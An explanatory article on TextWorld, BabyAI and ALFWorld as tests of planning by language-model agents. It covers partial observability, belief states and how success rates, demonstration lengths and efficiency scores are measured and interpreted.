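# TextWorld, BabyAI and similar game worlds as planning tests for language-model agents

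## TextWorld, BabyAI and worlds that agents see only in part

TextWorld and BabyAI are families of small simulated worlds in which researchers test how well a program carries out a task that takes many steps. TextWorld, a Python library that Microsoft Research released in 2018, generates text adventures in which the program reads a description of a room, types a command such as *open door*, and reads what happened. BabyAI, which came out of the Mila institute in Montreal the same year, generates errands on a grid of tiles, such as fetching a key or carrying a ball to a box. The people who built them wanted to train programs by rewarding success (reinforcement learning) or by having them copy solved examples (imitation learning). Researchers now also use both to test language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks each action.

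An agent in these worlds sees only part of the world's current state, a condition known as partial observability. It has to explore to find what the task needs, remember what it found, and make plans that allow for facts it does not know yet. Researchers therefore often treat scores in these worlds as evidence about planning, but how strong that evidence is for planning in general is an open question.

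### One game of each kind

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample game in which the player must put a tiny grape on a dusty bench in a "luxurious steam room". The player starts in another room, a dish-pit, and the text mentions a locked safe, a saucepan with a yellow passkey on it, a chilled sandwich on the floor and an exit to the south. When the player types *take sandwich*, the game prints "Taken." The player then types *inventory*, which shows a large stick of butter as well as the sandwich, and eats the sandwich by typing *eat it*.

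Five commands win the game: *go south*, *go south*, take the grape from a chipped shelf, *go west*, and put the grape on the bench. The first room's description gives no hint of the shelf or the steam room, and the safe, the passkey, the sandwich and the butter are not needed to win.

The BabyAI counterpart comes from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023), which turned BabyAI's grid into sentences. One sample mission is "open the purple door". The first observation lists seven things in view, including a locked purple door two steps right and three steps forward, a yellow key close by, and a purple key two steps to the left. The mission does not mention a key, so the agent has to infer that the locked purple door needs the purple one. The right first action is therefore *turn left*. After that turn,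 the observation lists two walls and the purple key. The door is now out of view, so the agent has to remember where it was. The mission can be finished in twelve actions: three to fetch the key, eight to get back and face the door, and one to open it.

### Acting on part of the facts

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Côté and colleagues define a text game as a POMDP with these parts:

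- $S$, the states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, with the place of every object, the condition of every door and the position of the player.
- $A$, the actions. (Strictly, Côté and colleagues take single words as actions, which the agent strings together into a command such as *go south*. Treating the whole command as the action changes nothing here.)
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transitions: the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. In TextWorld's generated games every command has a fixed result, so this probability is always 0 or 1.
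- $\Omega$, the possible observations, and $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward. A generated TextWorld game normally gives one positive reward, for reaching the goal.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

The agent tries to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Carta and colleagues add a set of goals to the definition, because in BabyAI the mission sentence determines which outcome earns the reward.

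The agent never receives the state $s$, and its latest observation may fit several states. Côté and colleagues give the example of a player who sees a blue locked chest. What the player should do next depends on whether they have already come across a blue key, but the text on the screen is the same either way, so an agent that acts only on the latest text cannot tell the two cases apart.

The mathematical remedy is the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible true states, given everything observed so far. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent assigns to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

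$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ weights each state by how well it fits what the agent then saw, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent with the correct belief state doesn't need the rest of its history. Neither TextWorld nor BabyAI supplies a belief state, so the agent has to build a substitute from its own memory.

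In a small example, a key is in one of three closed boxes, A, B and C, with equal probability, so the agent's starting belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The agent opens A and finds it empty. The probability of finding A empty is 0 if the key is in A and 1 if it is in B or C. Multiplying the starting belief by these probabilities gives (0, 1/3, 1/3), and dividing by the total of 2/3 gives the new belief, (0, 1/2, 1/2). If B is also empty, the belief becomes (0, 0, 1), and the agent still has to open C to get the key.

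An ideal agent therefore finds the key at the first, second or third opening with probability 1/3 each, which makes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 openings on average. No order of opening the boxes does better. An agent that receives the true state opens only one box. The ideal agent's extra opening comes from not knowing where the key is, so better planning cannot remove it. An agent that forgot its earlier tries and picked a box at random each time would need three openings on average, and better memory could remove that third opening. If the rules allowed only two openings, even the ideal agent would fail in one game out of three.

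### How TextWorld builds a game

TextWorld's generator takes a specification of the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest, and writes a playable game. A game state is a collection of logical facts, for instance that the fridge is in the kitchen, that it is open and that the apple is in it. Each game rule requires certain facts, removes some of them and adds new ones. The rule for opening a container requires the player and the container to be in the same room and the container to be closed; it removes the fact "closed" and adds the fact "open". The engine checks which rules apply to the current facts to list the admissible actions, the commands that would work at this step.

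The generator builds the map with a random walk on a grid. The user sets the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether doors separate the rooms. A smaller grid packs the rooms closer together and tends to produce loops. The generator then spreads objects evenly over the rooms.

A quest is a sequence of actions in which each one depends on the one before. Opening the fridge, taking the apple and eating it is a quest, because the player cannot take the apple from a closed fridge or eat it before taking it out. The generator can chain rules forward from a starting state, but the number of possible chains grows quickly with length, so it can also work backward from the goal. In the apple example, it begins with the player holding the apple, creates a fridge and puts the apple inside, then closes the fridge to produce the game's starting state. Both methods produce a winning sequence of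 commands, called a walkthrough, so every generated game has a solution.

Côté and colleagues list the chain structure of their quests as a limitation. Each step depends only on the step right before it, whereas hand-written adventures such as *Zork* often weave several sub-quests together. Their generator also has no other characters and no events that happen by themselves, such as a door that locks after ten turns.

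The last component turns facts into English. A context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into phrases, picks names for the objects and fills templates to describe rooms and goals. Adjectives also serve as hints, since a red key opens a red chest. The user can choose a "house" theme with varied wording or a "basic" theme that reduces the language to labels like *stand42*. Côté and colleagues print the grape game in both themes, with the same underlying puzzle.

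The game's text describes the current room and the player's possessions, but not the other rooms, the contents of closed containers or, sometimes, whether a chest is locked. Its replies can also be ambiguous, since it prints "Taken." whether the player took a key or an apple. The player also has to work out which commands the game accepts.

The engine stores all of these facts. An experimenter can give the agent a list of every object in the game, the admissible actions, the full state, or even a walkthrough from the current position. The engine updates the walkthrough as the player moves, so it can also give small rewards for each command that shortens the way to the goal. The difficulty settings thus cover the size of the world, the length of the quest, the richness of the language and the amount of hidden information. The experimenter can also set the goal text to spell out every action,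 name only the last one, or leave the player to discover the goal.

### Treasure Hunter, Coin Collector and the cooking games

Researchers use a few standard game types that the generator can produce in large numbers. Côté and colleagues introduced Treasure Hunter, in which the player must find the right one of two objects in a maze and loses by picking up the other. The first 10 of its 30 levels have five rooms without doors and a quest of one to five actions. Levels 11 to 20 have ten rooms, closed doors and containers that may need opening. Levels 21 to 30 have twenty rooms, locks and quests of up to twenty actions.

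*Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) introduces Coin Collector, a game that tests little besides navigation. The player starts at one end of a chain of rooms, and a coin lies at the other end. The only commands are the four directions and *take coin*. The level number is the length of the best path. The easy mode has no side rooms, the medium mode attaches one dead end to each room on the path, and the hard mode attaches two. Yuan and colleagues point out that, because the map has no loops, an agent can find the coin by always trying the exits in clockwise order from the one it came in by. This rule requires hardly any memory.

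Coin Collector is close to the three-box problem. *PDDLEGO* (2024), a paper on combining language models with classical planning programs, points out that such a program needs a complete description of the problem before it starts, which nobody can write for this game because the coin's location is unknown until the player enters its room. The paper therefore uses a fallback goal of going to an unvisited room when the coin is not in sight.

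How much harder a game is without the map depends on its settings. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a paper on exploration with large models, uses games of 40 rooms with a best path of 20 steps and a prompt that gives the player 25 steps. Suppose that the 20 other rooms are dead ends, one beside each room on the path, and that nothing in the text marks the right exit. Even an ideal player would then go wrong half the time at each junction, and every mistake would add two steps, one in and one out. Over about 19 junctions this adds some 19 steps, so the player would need close to 40 on average. A limit of 25 allows only two mistakes, and the chance of making two or fewer at 19 junctions is below one in a thousand. Under these assumptions, a perfect planner without the map would nearly always fail on a single try from the start.

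The cooking games add objects and processing to the search. The player finds a cookbook, collects the ingredients, cuts and cooks each one as the recipe requires, then prepares the meal and eats it. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games for testing language models, uses a version with 13 rooms, up to five ingredients and a limit of 80 steps. The stove fries, the oven roasts and the barbecue grills. Using the wrong one loses the game, so a player can make an irreversible mistake, unlike in Coin Collector. Order matters too, since the prompt instructs the player to cut food before cooking it. *BALROG* also includes Treasure Hunter at level 30, excluding games with a solution of 20 steps or fewer, and Coin Collector with the same 40 rooms and 20-step path.

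### BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid instead of rooms described in text. It is built on MiniGrid, a lightweight simulator in which each tile holds at most one object, which can be a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal square in one of six colours. The agent occupies a tile and faces one of four directions. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or drop an object, toggle (which opens a door) or declare itself done.

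At each step the agent receives the mission sentence and a view of the 7×7 tiles in the direction it faces, including its own. It cannot see through walls or closed doors. The view consists of three numbers for each tile rather than a picture. The numbers give the type of object, its colour and, for doors, whether they are open, closed or locked. The larger levels have nine rooms in a 3×3 grid with 36 floor tiles each, 324 in all, so the 49 tiles in view are at most a small part of the world.

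Missions are written in what the paper calls Baby Language, a small subset of English with an exact grammar. A clause tells the agent to go to something, pick something up, open a door, or put one thing next to another. A description consists of an article, an optional colour, a type of object and an optional location such as "on your left". One or two clauses joined by *and* make a part, and a mission is either one part or two parts joined by *then* or *after you*. The paper puts the number of possible instructions at 2.48 × 10¹⁹, nearly all of which come from combining clauses built from a very small vocabulary. The figure follows from the grammar. Two articles, seven colour options and five location options give 70 descriptions for each of the four object types. That allows 280 clauses for *go to*, 210 for *pick up* (doors can't be picked up), 70 for *open*, and 210 × 280 = 58,800 for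 *put next to*, or 59,360 in total. Single clauses and pairs together give about 3.52 × 10⁹ parts, and joining two parts with either *then* or *after you* gives 2.48 × 10¹⁹ missions.

The sentences leave much unsaid. An agent may have to find a key or push an obstacle aside without any mention of it in the mission. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues break the necessary abilities down into 13 competencies, such as navigating a maze, ignoring irrelevant objects, or guessing that a door needs unlocking. From these they assemble 19 levels. A level is a distribution of missions, and a mission is an instruction together with a starting state, so each level can produce new missions without end. These seven give an idea of the range:

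| Level | The mission | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | Reach the only object in a single room | Moving about; the agent can ignore the sentence |
| GoToLocal | Go to a named object among others in a single room | Understanding which object the sentence means |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | Carrying |
| GoTo | Go to a named object somewhere in nine rooms | Exploration through doors |
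| Unlock | Open a locked door | Finding the matching key |
| GoToImpUnlock | Go to an object that may lie behind a locked door | Inferring that a key is needed at all |
| BossLevel | Any sentence of Baby Language | All 13 competencies together |

A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has succeeded. It interprets each instruction using the rules of the grammar, so the agent can satisfy "go to a red door" by going to any red door. Tasks joined by *then* or *after* must be done in a particular order, while tasks joined by *and* can be done in any order.

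The platform also includes an expert bot, a hand-written program that solves missions on every level and so produces demonstrations for other agents to copy. The bot receives each instruction already broken into its parts, so it does not have to understand English. It turns the instruction into subgoals of six kinds: open, close, pick up, drop, go next to something, and explore. It keeps these on a stack and always works on the top one. If the mission is to go to a ball that the bot has not yet seen, it puts "explore" on top of "go next to the ball". If it then runs into a locked door, it adds a search for a key, and if an obstacle is in front of the key, it adds another subgoal. When the bot completes a subgoal, it removes it and returns to the one underneath.

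The bot also records the tiles it has seen and uses only information from those tiles, so its demonstrations include the detours that any agent without a map has to make. A TextWorld walkthrough, such as the five commands that deliver the grape, has no such detours because its generator has access to the full state. The bot still falls short of an ideal agent, because it records only whether a tile has been seen, without attaching probabilities, and heads for the closest unexplored tile when it has no better option.

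### Turning the grid into text

A language model cannot do much with a block of numbers, and Carta and colleagues therefore wrote BabyAI-Text, a layer around BabyAI that describes each view in fixed sentence patterns. One pattern reports an object and its location, a second does the same for doors and adds whether they are open or closed, and a third reports what the agent carries. Locations are counts of steps to the left or right and forward. Walls are the only objects that extend over several tiles, and the text gives the distance to their nearest point. The six commands are the words *turn left*, *turn right*, *go forward*, *pick up*, *drop* and *toggle*. (Carta and colleagues give the view as 6×6 tiles, where the original paper has 7×7.)

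The translation removes the need for perception, but the agent still has to reason about geometry. It has to understand that an object "1 step forward" is directly ahead, so the next action should be *pick up* and another *go forward* would achieve nothing. Each time the agent turns left or right, the directions to all the objects change. TextWorld does not require this reasoning, because objects in a room have no positions relative to the player, who can reach any of them.

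Each description covers only the agent's current view, so the agent needs another source of memory. Carta and colleagues put the last three observations and the last two actions into the prompt. Paglieri and colleagues, who use five BabyAI-Text tasks in their benchmark, keep 16 observations. These choices are part of the harness (the code and prompt that connect a model to the game), and they differ between studies even when the game world is the same.

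### ALFWorld and the word "embodied"

Language-model papers also often use a third world, ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built by joining TextWorld to a household simulator. The simulator side comes from ALFRED, a benchmark of everyday chores in 3D rooms. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that ALFRED has about 8,000 expert demonstrations averaging 50 steps each, and that some of its actions cannot be undone. An agent in ALFRED sees camera images, moves in small increments, and picks an object by marking its pixels.

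Shridhar and colleagues describe each ALFRED scene in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and use the TextWorld engine to turn it into an equivalent text game. The games cover six types of chore in 120 rooms: put an object somewhere, do the same with two objects, examine something under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool something and then put it away. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in rooms not seen in training. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a typical opening: the player is in the middle of a room, the text lists an armchair, a coffee table and so on, and the task is to put a pillow in the armchair. The opening text names every place where an object could be but not which one holds the pillow, so the agent searches drawers and shelves much as it would search the three boxes, though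 it can use common sense about where pillows usually are.

The text version leaves out much of the simulator's detail. *Go to fridge* is a single command, while the simulator needs a series of small movements around the furniture. *Heat* stands for a whole routine with the microwave. Objects have no size, so a large pot fits in a small microwave. Shridhar and colleagues therefore call the text side "abstract" and reserve "embodied" for the 3D side. Later papers use these terms more loosely. For example, the 2026 paper with the pillow calls ALFWorld a text-based embodied environment.

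The looser use of the word is defensible only in a limited sense. In all these worlds the agent has a location that affects what it can observe and do, and its actions change what it observes next. BabyAI adds a direction to face and distances to cover. None of the text versions involves camera images or control of a limb, which many readers will expect from the word. Some visual experiments also make perception easier. *AgentSpec* (2026), which runs agents on seven ALFRED chores, gives them first-person images and a written list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres.

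### Why researchers use such worlds

The most obvious reason to use simple worlds is that they need less computation. MiniGrid runs at more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose a flat grid over a 3D scene because they needed many repeated training runs. Shridhar and colleagues measured 6.1 training episodes (attempts at a task) per second in the text version of their chores and 0.9 in the 3D simulator. The text version also needs no graphics processor for rendering.

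Fresh instances also matter because an agent that has played the same hand-written game often enough can succeed by repeating what worked. Côté and colleagues generated 100 Treasure Hunter games for each difficulty level they tested and let each agent see every game only once, so that it could not memorise them. Paglieri and colleagues chose their six games partly because an agent is unlikely to meet the same instance twice.

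The worlds also allow exact checking, because the program holds the complete state and can look up whether an agent has succeeded. Nobody has to judge the answer. The complete state also lets a researcher give an agent one hidden fact and measure how much it helps.

Adjustable difficulty lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. Carta and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant objects in a room (4, 8 or 16) and the number of available actions (3, 6 or 9), keeping everything else fixed. They adapted BabyAI partly because most text worlds do not offer this control.

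Generating new games does not stop an agent from exploiting what the games have in common, because the generator varies the rooms, names and goals but keeps the rules the same. The clockwise rule, for example, solves every Coin Collector maze, including ones no agent has seen before, without a map or a plan.

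## How success rate and demonstration length are measured

The main score in these worlds is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the step limit. An agent that follows the clockwise rule through a maze therefore gets the same credit as one that draws a map and plans a route, if both arrive in time. Researchers often report the length of an expert's solution alongside the success rate, as a rough guide to how much the task demands. To interpret these numbers, readers need to know who produced the solution, how many steps the agent was allowed and how many episodes it played.

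### Success, reward and the 99% line

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues define the success rate in BabyAI as the share of a level's missions that the agent completes within $n_{max}$ steps. This limit is higher for missions with larger environments and longer instructions. Every action uses one step, including turning on the spot or pushing against a wall.

For agents that learn by reinforcement, the platform also pays a reward. A failed mission earns 0, and a successful one that took $n$ steps earns

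$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{n_{max}}$$

With a limit of 64 steps, success earns 0.92 after 6 steps, 0.55 after 32 and 0.1 on the last possible step. The Farama Foundation's current MiniGrid documentation still gives the same formula on its *One Room S8* page.

Mean reward and success rate can rank two agents differently. Suppose agent A completes 80% of its missions and uses a tenth of the step limit each time, while agent B completes all of them and uses half the limit. A earns 0.91 per success, so its mean reward is 0.73, and B's is 0.55. Mean reward also can't be read as a success rate, since A's 0.73 corresponds to a success rate of 80%.

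Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call a level solved when the success rate reaches 99%, which allows five failures in 512 missions. They use this threshold to define sample efficiency as the smallest number of demonstrations or training episodes an agent needs to solve a level. To reduce the effect of noise, they average the success rate over ten successive measurements of 512 episodes each.

BabyAI's main results table gives, for each level, the highest success rate that a network trained on a million demonstrations reached on 512 validation missions. The highest of many noisy readings tends to lie above the true rate. For a network with a constant true rate of 75%, tested 20 times on 512 fresh missions each time, a single reading would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the best of the 20 would average about 78.6%. The effect is much smaller near 100% because the readings vary less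 (at 99% the standard error is 0.4 points). Some entries are probably averages over several readings, because the table lists GoToObjMaze at 99.9%, which a single reading on 512 missions can't give (511 successes make 99.8%).

### What a demonstration length contains

The same table lists the mean and standard deviation of demonstration length, which is the number of actions the expert bot takes to complete a task. On GoToLocal, where the agent must go to a named object in a single room, the mean is 5.04, since the bot only has to turn towards the object and walk up to it.

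GoTo uses the same kind of sentence but puts the agent in a maze of nine rooms, and the mean demonstration length rises to 56.8 steps. The maze is 20 tiles across (three rooms of six tiles, with two walls between them), so two random tiles are about 13 forward moves apart on average, and opposite corners are 38 apart. A bot with a map would need more than 13 steps, since it has to turn, open doors and detour through connected rooms. But the mean is more than four times the average distance, so much of the difference must come from exploring rooms that don't hold the object and walking back out.

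The bot finds its way with a shortest-path search over the tiles it has seen, so each leg is short, but the order of the legs is partly luck. If the ball is in the room on the left and the nearest unexplored tile is on the right, the bot goes right and has to come back, while an agent that happened to turn left first would finish sooner. Demonstration length is therefore the length of one competent expert's solution, and an agent can sometimes finish in fewer steps.

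On GoTo, demonstration length has a mean of 56.8 steps and a standard deviation of 46.7. Since length cannot be negative, a spread this wide means the distribution is skewed, with many short missions in which the object is close to the start and some very long ones.

TextWorld walkthroughs leave out the steps spent searching, and figures for ALFWorld suggest that these can make up most of a game. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text games for testing language models, gives a mean walkthrough length of 5.8 steps for its 12 ALFWorld games. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a hand-written ALFWorld expert that has to search for objects as an agent does. The expert completed 90.3% of the 134 games set in unseen rooms within 50 steps. It averaged 20.7 steps with every failure counted as 50,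 which works out to about 17.6 steps per completed game. The two sets of games differ, but search is the likeliest reason for the threefold gap.

Bots for the same world can differ in whether they have to explore. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) shows the model the complete BabyAI grid and takes its reference solutions from a bot that the paper calls near-optimal. These solutions include no exploration, so their lengths can't be compared with those in the original BabyAI table. Deußer and colleagues describe the original BabyAI bot as knowing where unseen objects are, but Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built it to use only tiles it has already seen.

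### Do longer levels turn out harder?

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues remark that, as a general rule, levels with longer demonstrations tend to be harder to solve. These ten of their 19 levels, sorted by length, allow a test:

| Level | Demonstration length (mean ± standard deviation) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 5.04 ± 2.76 | 99.8 |
| PutNextLocal | 12.4 ± 4.54 | 99.2 |
| Open | 31.5 ± 30.5 | 100 |
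| GoTo | 56.8 ± 46.7 | 99.4 |
| GoToObjMaze | 70.8 ± 48.9 | 99.9 |
| GoToSeq | 72.7 ± 52.2 | 95.4 |
| SynthSeq | 81.8 ± 61.3 | 87.7 |
| BossLevel | 84.3 ± 64.5 | 77 |
| PutNext | 89.9 ± 49.6 | 98.8 |
| GoToImpUnlock | 110 ± 81.9 | 87.2 |

(The paper's text gives 100.0% for all single-room levels. The table has 99.2% to 100%.)

Levels with longer demonstrations tend to have lower success rates. The rank correlation between length and success, which would be −1 if the two orderings were exactly reversed and 1 if they agreed, is about −0.77 over all 19 levels. Part of that comes from the six single-room levels, which all have short demonstrations and high success rates. Among the 13 levels with nine rooms, the correlation weakens to about −0.59.

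On some levels, demonstration length is a poor guide to the network's success rate. GoToObjMaze demonstrations average 71 steps, fourteen times as many as GoToLocal's, yet the network fails only 0.1% of GoToObjMaze missions. PutNext demonstrations average nearly six steps more than BossLevel's, but the network fails 1.2% of PutNext missions and 23% of BossLevel missions.

The kind of mission explains these cases better than length does. GoToObjMaze has a single object, so the agent can ignore the instruction and wander until it finds the object. In PutNext, the mission is always to put one object next to another. A BossLevel mission can be any instruction in Baby Language, and the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments* page calls the level a superset of all the others. Only four of the 19 levels require the agent to carry out a sequence of instructions or to guess that it needs a key: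 GoToSeq, SynthSeq, GoToImpUnlock and BossLevel. The network's success rate is at most 95.4% on these four and at least 97.3% on the other fifteen.

These figures all measure how hard a level is to learn from a million demonstrations, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is to carry out. A million demonstrations repeat PutNext's few sentence patterns many times but include only a tiny fraction of BossLevel's 10¹⁹ sentences.

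Deußer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by holding solution length fixed. They generated Coin Collector games in three layouts: a chain of rooms without dead ends, a chain with dead ends off it, and a chain with dead ends placed at random. The TextWorld solver needs exactly ten steps in each. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, won 9 of ten games in the first layout, 8 in the second and 1 in the third. Solution length does not reflect this difference when it leaves out search.

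### The compounding argument

The usual explanation of why long tasks are hard is that errors compound. Let each step carry a probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake that ruins the episode, independently of all other steps. The agent then gets through $N$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If an agent makes an error on ε = 2% of steps, its success rate is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% on a 5-step task, about 60% at 25 steps and about 18% at 85 steps, roughly the length of a BossLevel demonstration. An agent that looks nearly competent on GoToLocal would therefore fail most BossLevel tasks with the same error rate per step.

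Solving the formula for length gives $N = \ln s / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$. For $s$ = 50%, this is 34 steps at an error rate of 2%, 69 steps at 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look like diminishing returns, can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Researchers who measure the 50% point directly call it the planning horizon (L50).

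If every mission in the BabyAI table had its level's mean length, the formula would give a fatal error rate per step of 0.31% for BossLevel (77% success), 0.013% for PutNext (98.8%) and 0.0014% for GoToObjMaze (99.9%). The highest rate is about 200 times the lowest, so no single per-step rate describes the method, let alone the game world.

Applying the formula to the mean length also underestimates the success rate when mission lengths vary, because the agent completes short missions far more often than long ones. For example, a level with GoTo's mean of 57 steps could have equal numbers of 10-step and 104-step missions. At a 2% error rate per step, the agent would complete 82% of the short missions and 12% of the long ones, or 47% overall, but the formula applied to the mean gives 32%.

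In BabyAI, a mistake need not ruin an episode, because an agent can undo nearly any mistake, for example by turning back after a wrong turn or picking up an object it dropped in the wrong place. Success therefore depends on the step limit as well as on step accuracy. Suppose a task needs 85 correct actions, the agent has a 2% chance of a slip at each attempt, and each slip uses two extra steps, one for the wrong action and one to undo it. The agent slips fewer than two times on average. It succeeds 99% of the time with a limit of 95 steps, which leaves room for five slips, but only 48% of the time with a limit of 88, which leaves room for one. If a single slip were fatal, it would succeed 18% of the time.

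Many text games contain fatal mistakes. Cui and colleagues report that TextWorld and the human-written games in their suite have dead states, in which the player can no longer finish without a reset, and that ALFWorld does not. The compounding formula suits a cooking game, where frying an ingredient that should be roasted ends the attempt, better than it suits a maze.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, which pushes success below the formula. For example, an agent may walk into a wall and repeat the same move until time runs out. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula with measured results on agent tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to stick to a wrong hypothesis once they have formed one.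 Its averages over ten models fit the formula no better. From the shortest tasks to the longest, they were 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%, and a constant error rate cannot produce the small rise at the end.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the argument in a form that covers both directions:

$$P(\text{no fatal failure by step } N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the probability that the fatal failure happens at step $t$, given that it has not happened earlier. If $\lambda_t$ is constant, this reduces to the compounding formula. The paper reports several results that fit a rate that rises after a first error, but it cautions that errors are not assigned at random, so harder tasks may produce both more early errors and more final failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model and finds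 that outcomes tend to split into runs that go well and runs that derail completely. The formula is probably best used in game worlds as a baseline too, for asking why a measured curve falls faster or slower than the formula predicts.

### Partial credit

A success rate counts a nearly finished task as a failure, while a progress score measures the share of a game's points or subgoals that the agent reached. Paglieri and colleagues use both in BALROG, scoring each BabyAI episode 0 or 100 and each TextWorld episode by the percentage of its achievements that the agent reached.

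A BabyAI score of 40 means that the agent completed 40% of its missions, but a TextWorld score of 40 could also mean that the agent got 40% of the way through every game and won none. In the hardest cooking games that Deußer and colleagues generated, the model Jev won none of ten but had a progress score of 22%. Success rate and progress score are equal in Coin Collector, where the only point is for the coin.

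Progress scores also depend on the judgement of whoever assigned the points. Cui and colleagues put all their games on a scale from 0 to 100, using each game's own scoring rules, but a point can take three commands to earn in one game and fifty in another. ALFWorld gives a reward only when the task is complete, so an agent that finds and cleans a mug but carries it to the wrong table scores zero.

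### Measures of efficiency

Some researchers want credit for directness as well as for success. The standard measure comes from robot navigation, where Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. For example, if the shortest path is 10 moves in each of three episodes, and the agent reaches the goal in 10 moves in the first, reaches it in 25 in the second and fails in the third, the terms are 1, 0.4 and 0. The SPL is their mean, 0.47, while the success rate is 67%. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks in Minecraft,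 uses this measure. It computes one reference path per task with a standard shortest-path algorithm and scores every model against it.

BabyAI's reward also favours speed, but it compares the agent's steps with the step limit rather than the shortest path. If the shortest path is 5 steps, the limit is 64 and the agent takes 20, the BabyAI reward is 0.72 and the SPL term is 0.25.

SPL penalizes even an ideal agent in worlds that the agent sees only in part, because it compares the agent's path with the shortest one, which the agent can't reliably find without a map. In the three-box problem, an ideal agent needs one, two or three openings with equal probability, while the shortest solution is always one. If path length is counted in openings, the ideal agent averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 ≈ 0.61, which is the best possible average. Anderson and colleagues recommend calibrating the measure by having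 people do the same tasks, and expect 0.5 to be a good result in unfamiliar, reasonably complex environments.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL doesn't penalise pausing or turning on the spot, because neither lengthens the path. Turns make up a good part of any BabyAI solution, so counting actions is the better choice there.

Deußer and colleagues report three further numbers:

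- Mean steps per episode, with each failure counted at the full step limit. This mixes speed and success. Jev averaged 35.3 steps on missions to go to an object, but half of those missions were failures at 64 steps each, so its successes took only about 6.6 steps. The bot averaged 5.3.
- Step accuracy, the share of steps at which the agent picks the action the expert would pick in that state. The expert gives an answer even after the agent has gone astray. Where several actions are equally good the figure is too low, because it credits only one of them.
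- Repeat rate, which counts how often the agent does the same thing, with the same result, as it did one or two steps earlier. It picks up agents that walk in circles or push against the same wall.

### How many episodes a score rests on

Paglieri and colleagues run 25 episodes for each BabyAI task and 20 for each TextWorld task. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 25 episodes, its success rate is 80%, but the true rates reasonably compatible with that result run from about 61% to 91% (the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples). An agent with 16 successes has a rate of 64% and an interval from about 45% to 80%, so 80% against 64% on one task is weak evidence that the first agent is better.

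Running more episodes narrows the interval slowly, since it takes about four times as many to halve its width. At 80% success, the interval is about 72% to 86% with 125 episodes and 76% to 83% with 512. With only ten episodes, even ten wins are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The drop from 8 wins in ten to 1 in the Coin Collector layouts is still too large to be chance, because the intervals, roughly 49% to 94% and 2% to 40%, don't overlap.

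A score isn't always based on the number of episodes the paper describes. BALROG's five BabyAI tasks should add up to 125 missions per model. For a model that scored 73.2, 125 missions would give a standard error of 4.0 points, which matches the table. For another that scored 68.0, they would give 4.2, but the table lists 6.6. That error fits 50 missions, so the second model apparently played fewer than half as many as the first.

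Playing a new game improves an estimate of success rate more than repeating an old one. Cui and colleagues run each model five times on each of their games. Five runs of the same ten TextWorld games show how much a model's play varies from run to run, but the sample is still only ten games. BabyAI avoids this problem because each episode can be a new mission.

Two agents are easier to compare when they play the same missions. Missions that both complete or both fail don't show which agent is better, so the comparison can use only the missions that one completes and the other fails. Deußer and colleagues compare two prompts this way on the same 250 missions.

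### Step limits and averages

A success rate depends on the step limit. In the 40-room Coin Collector maze, with one dead end beside each room on the path, a perfect player without a map nearly always fails under a limit of 25 steps. Under the 80-step limit in BALROG's TextWorld prompt, the same player always succeeds, because it needs only 58 steps even if it goes wrong at all 19 junctions.

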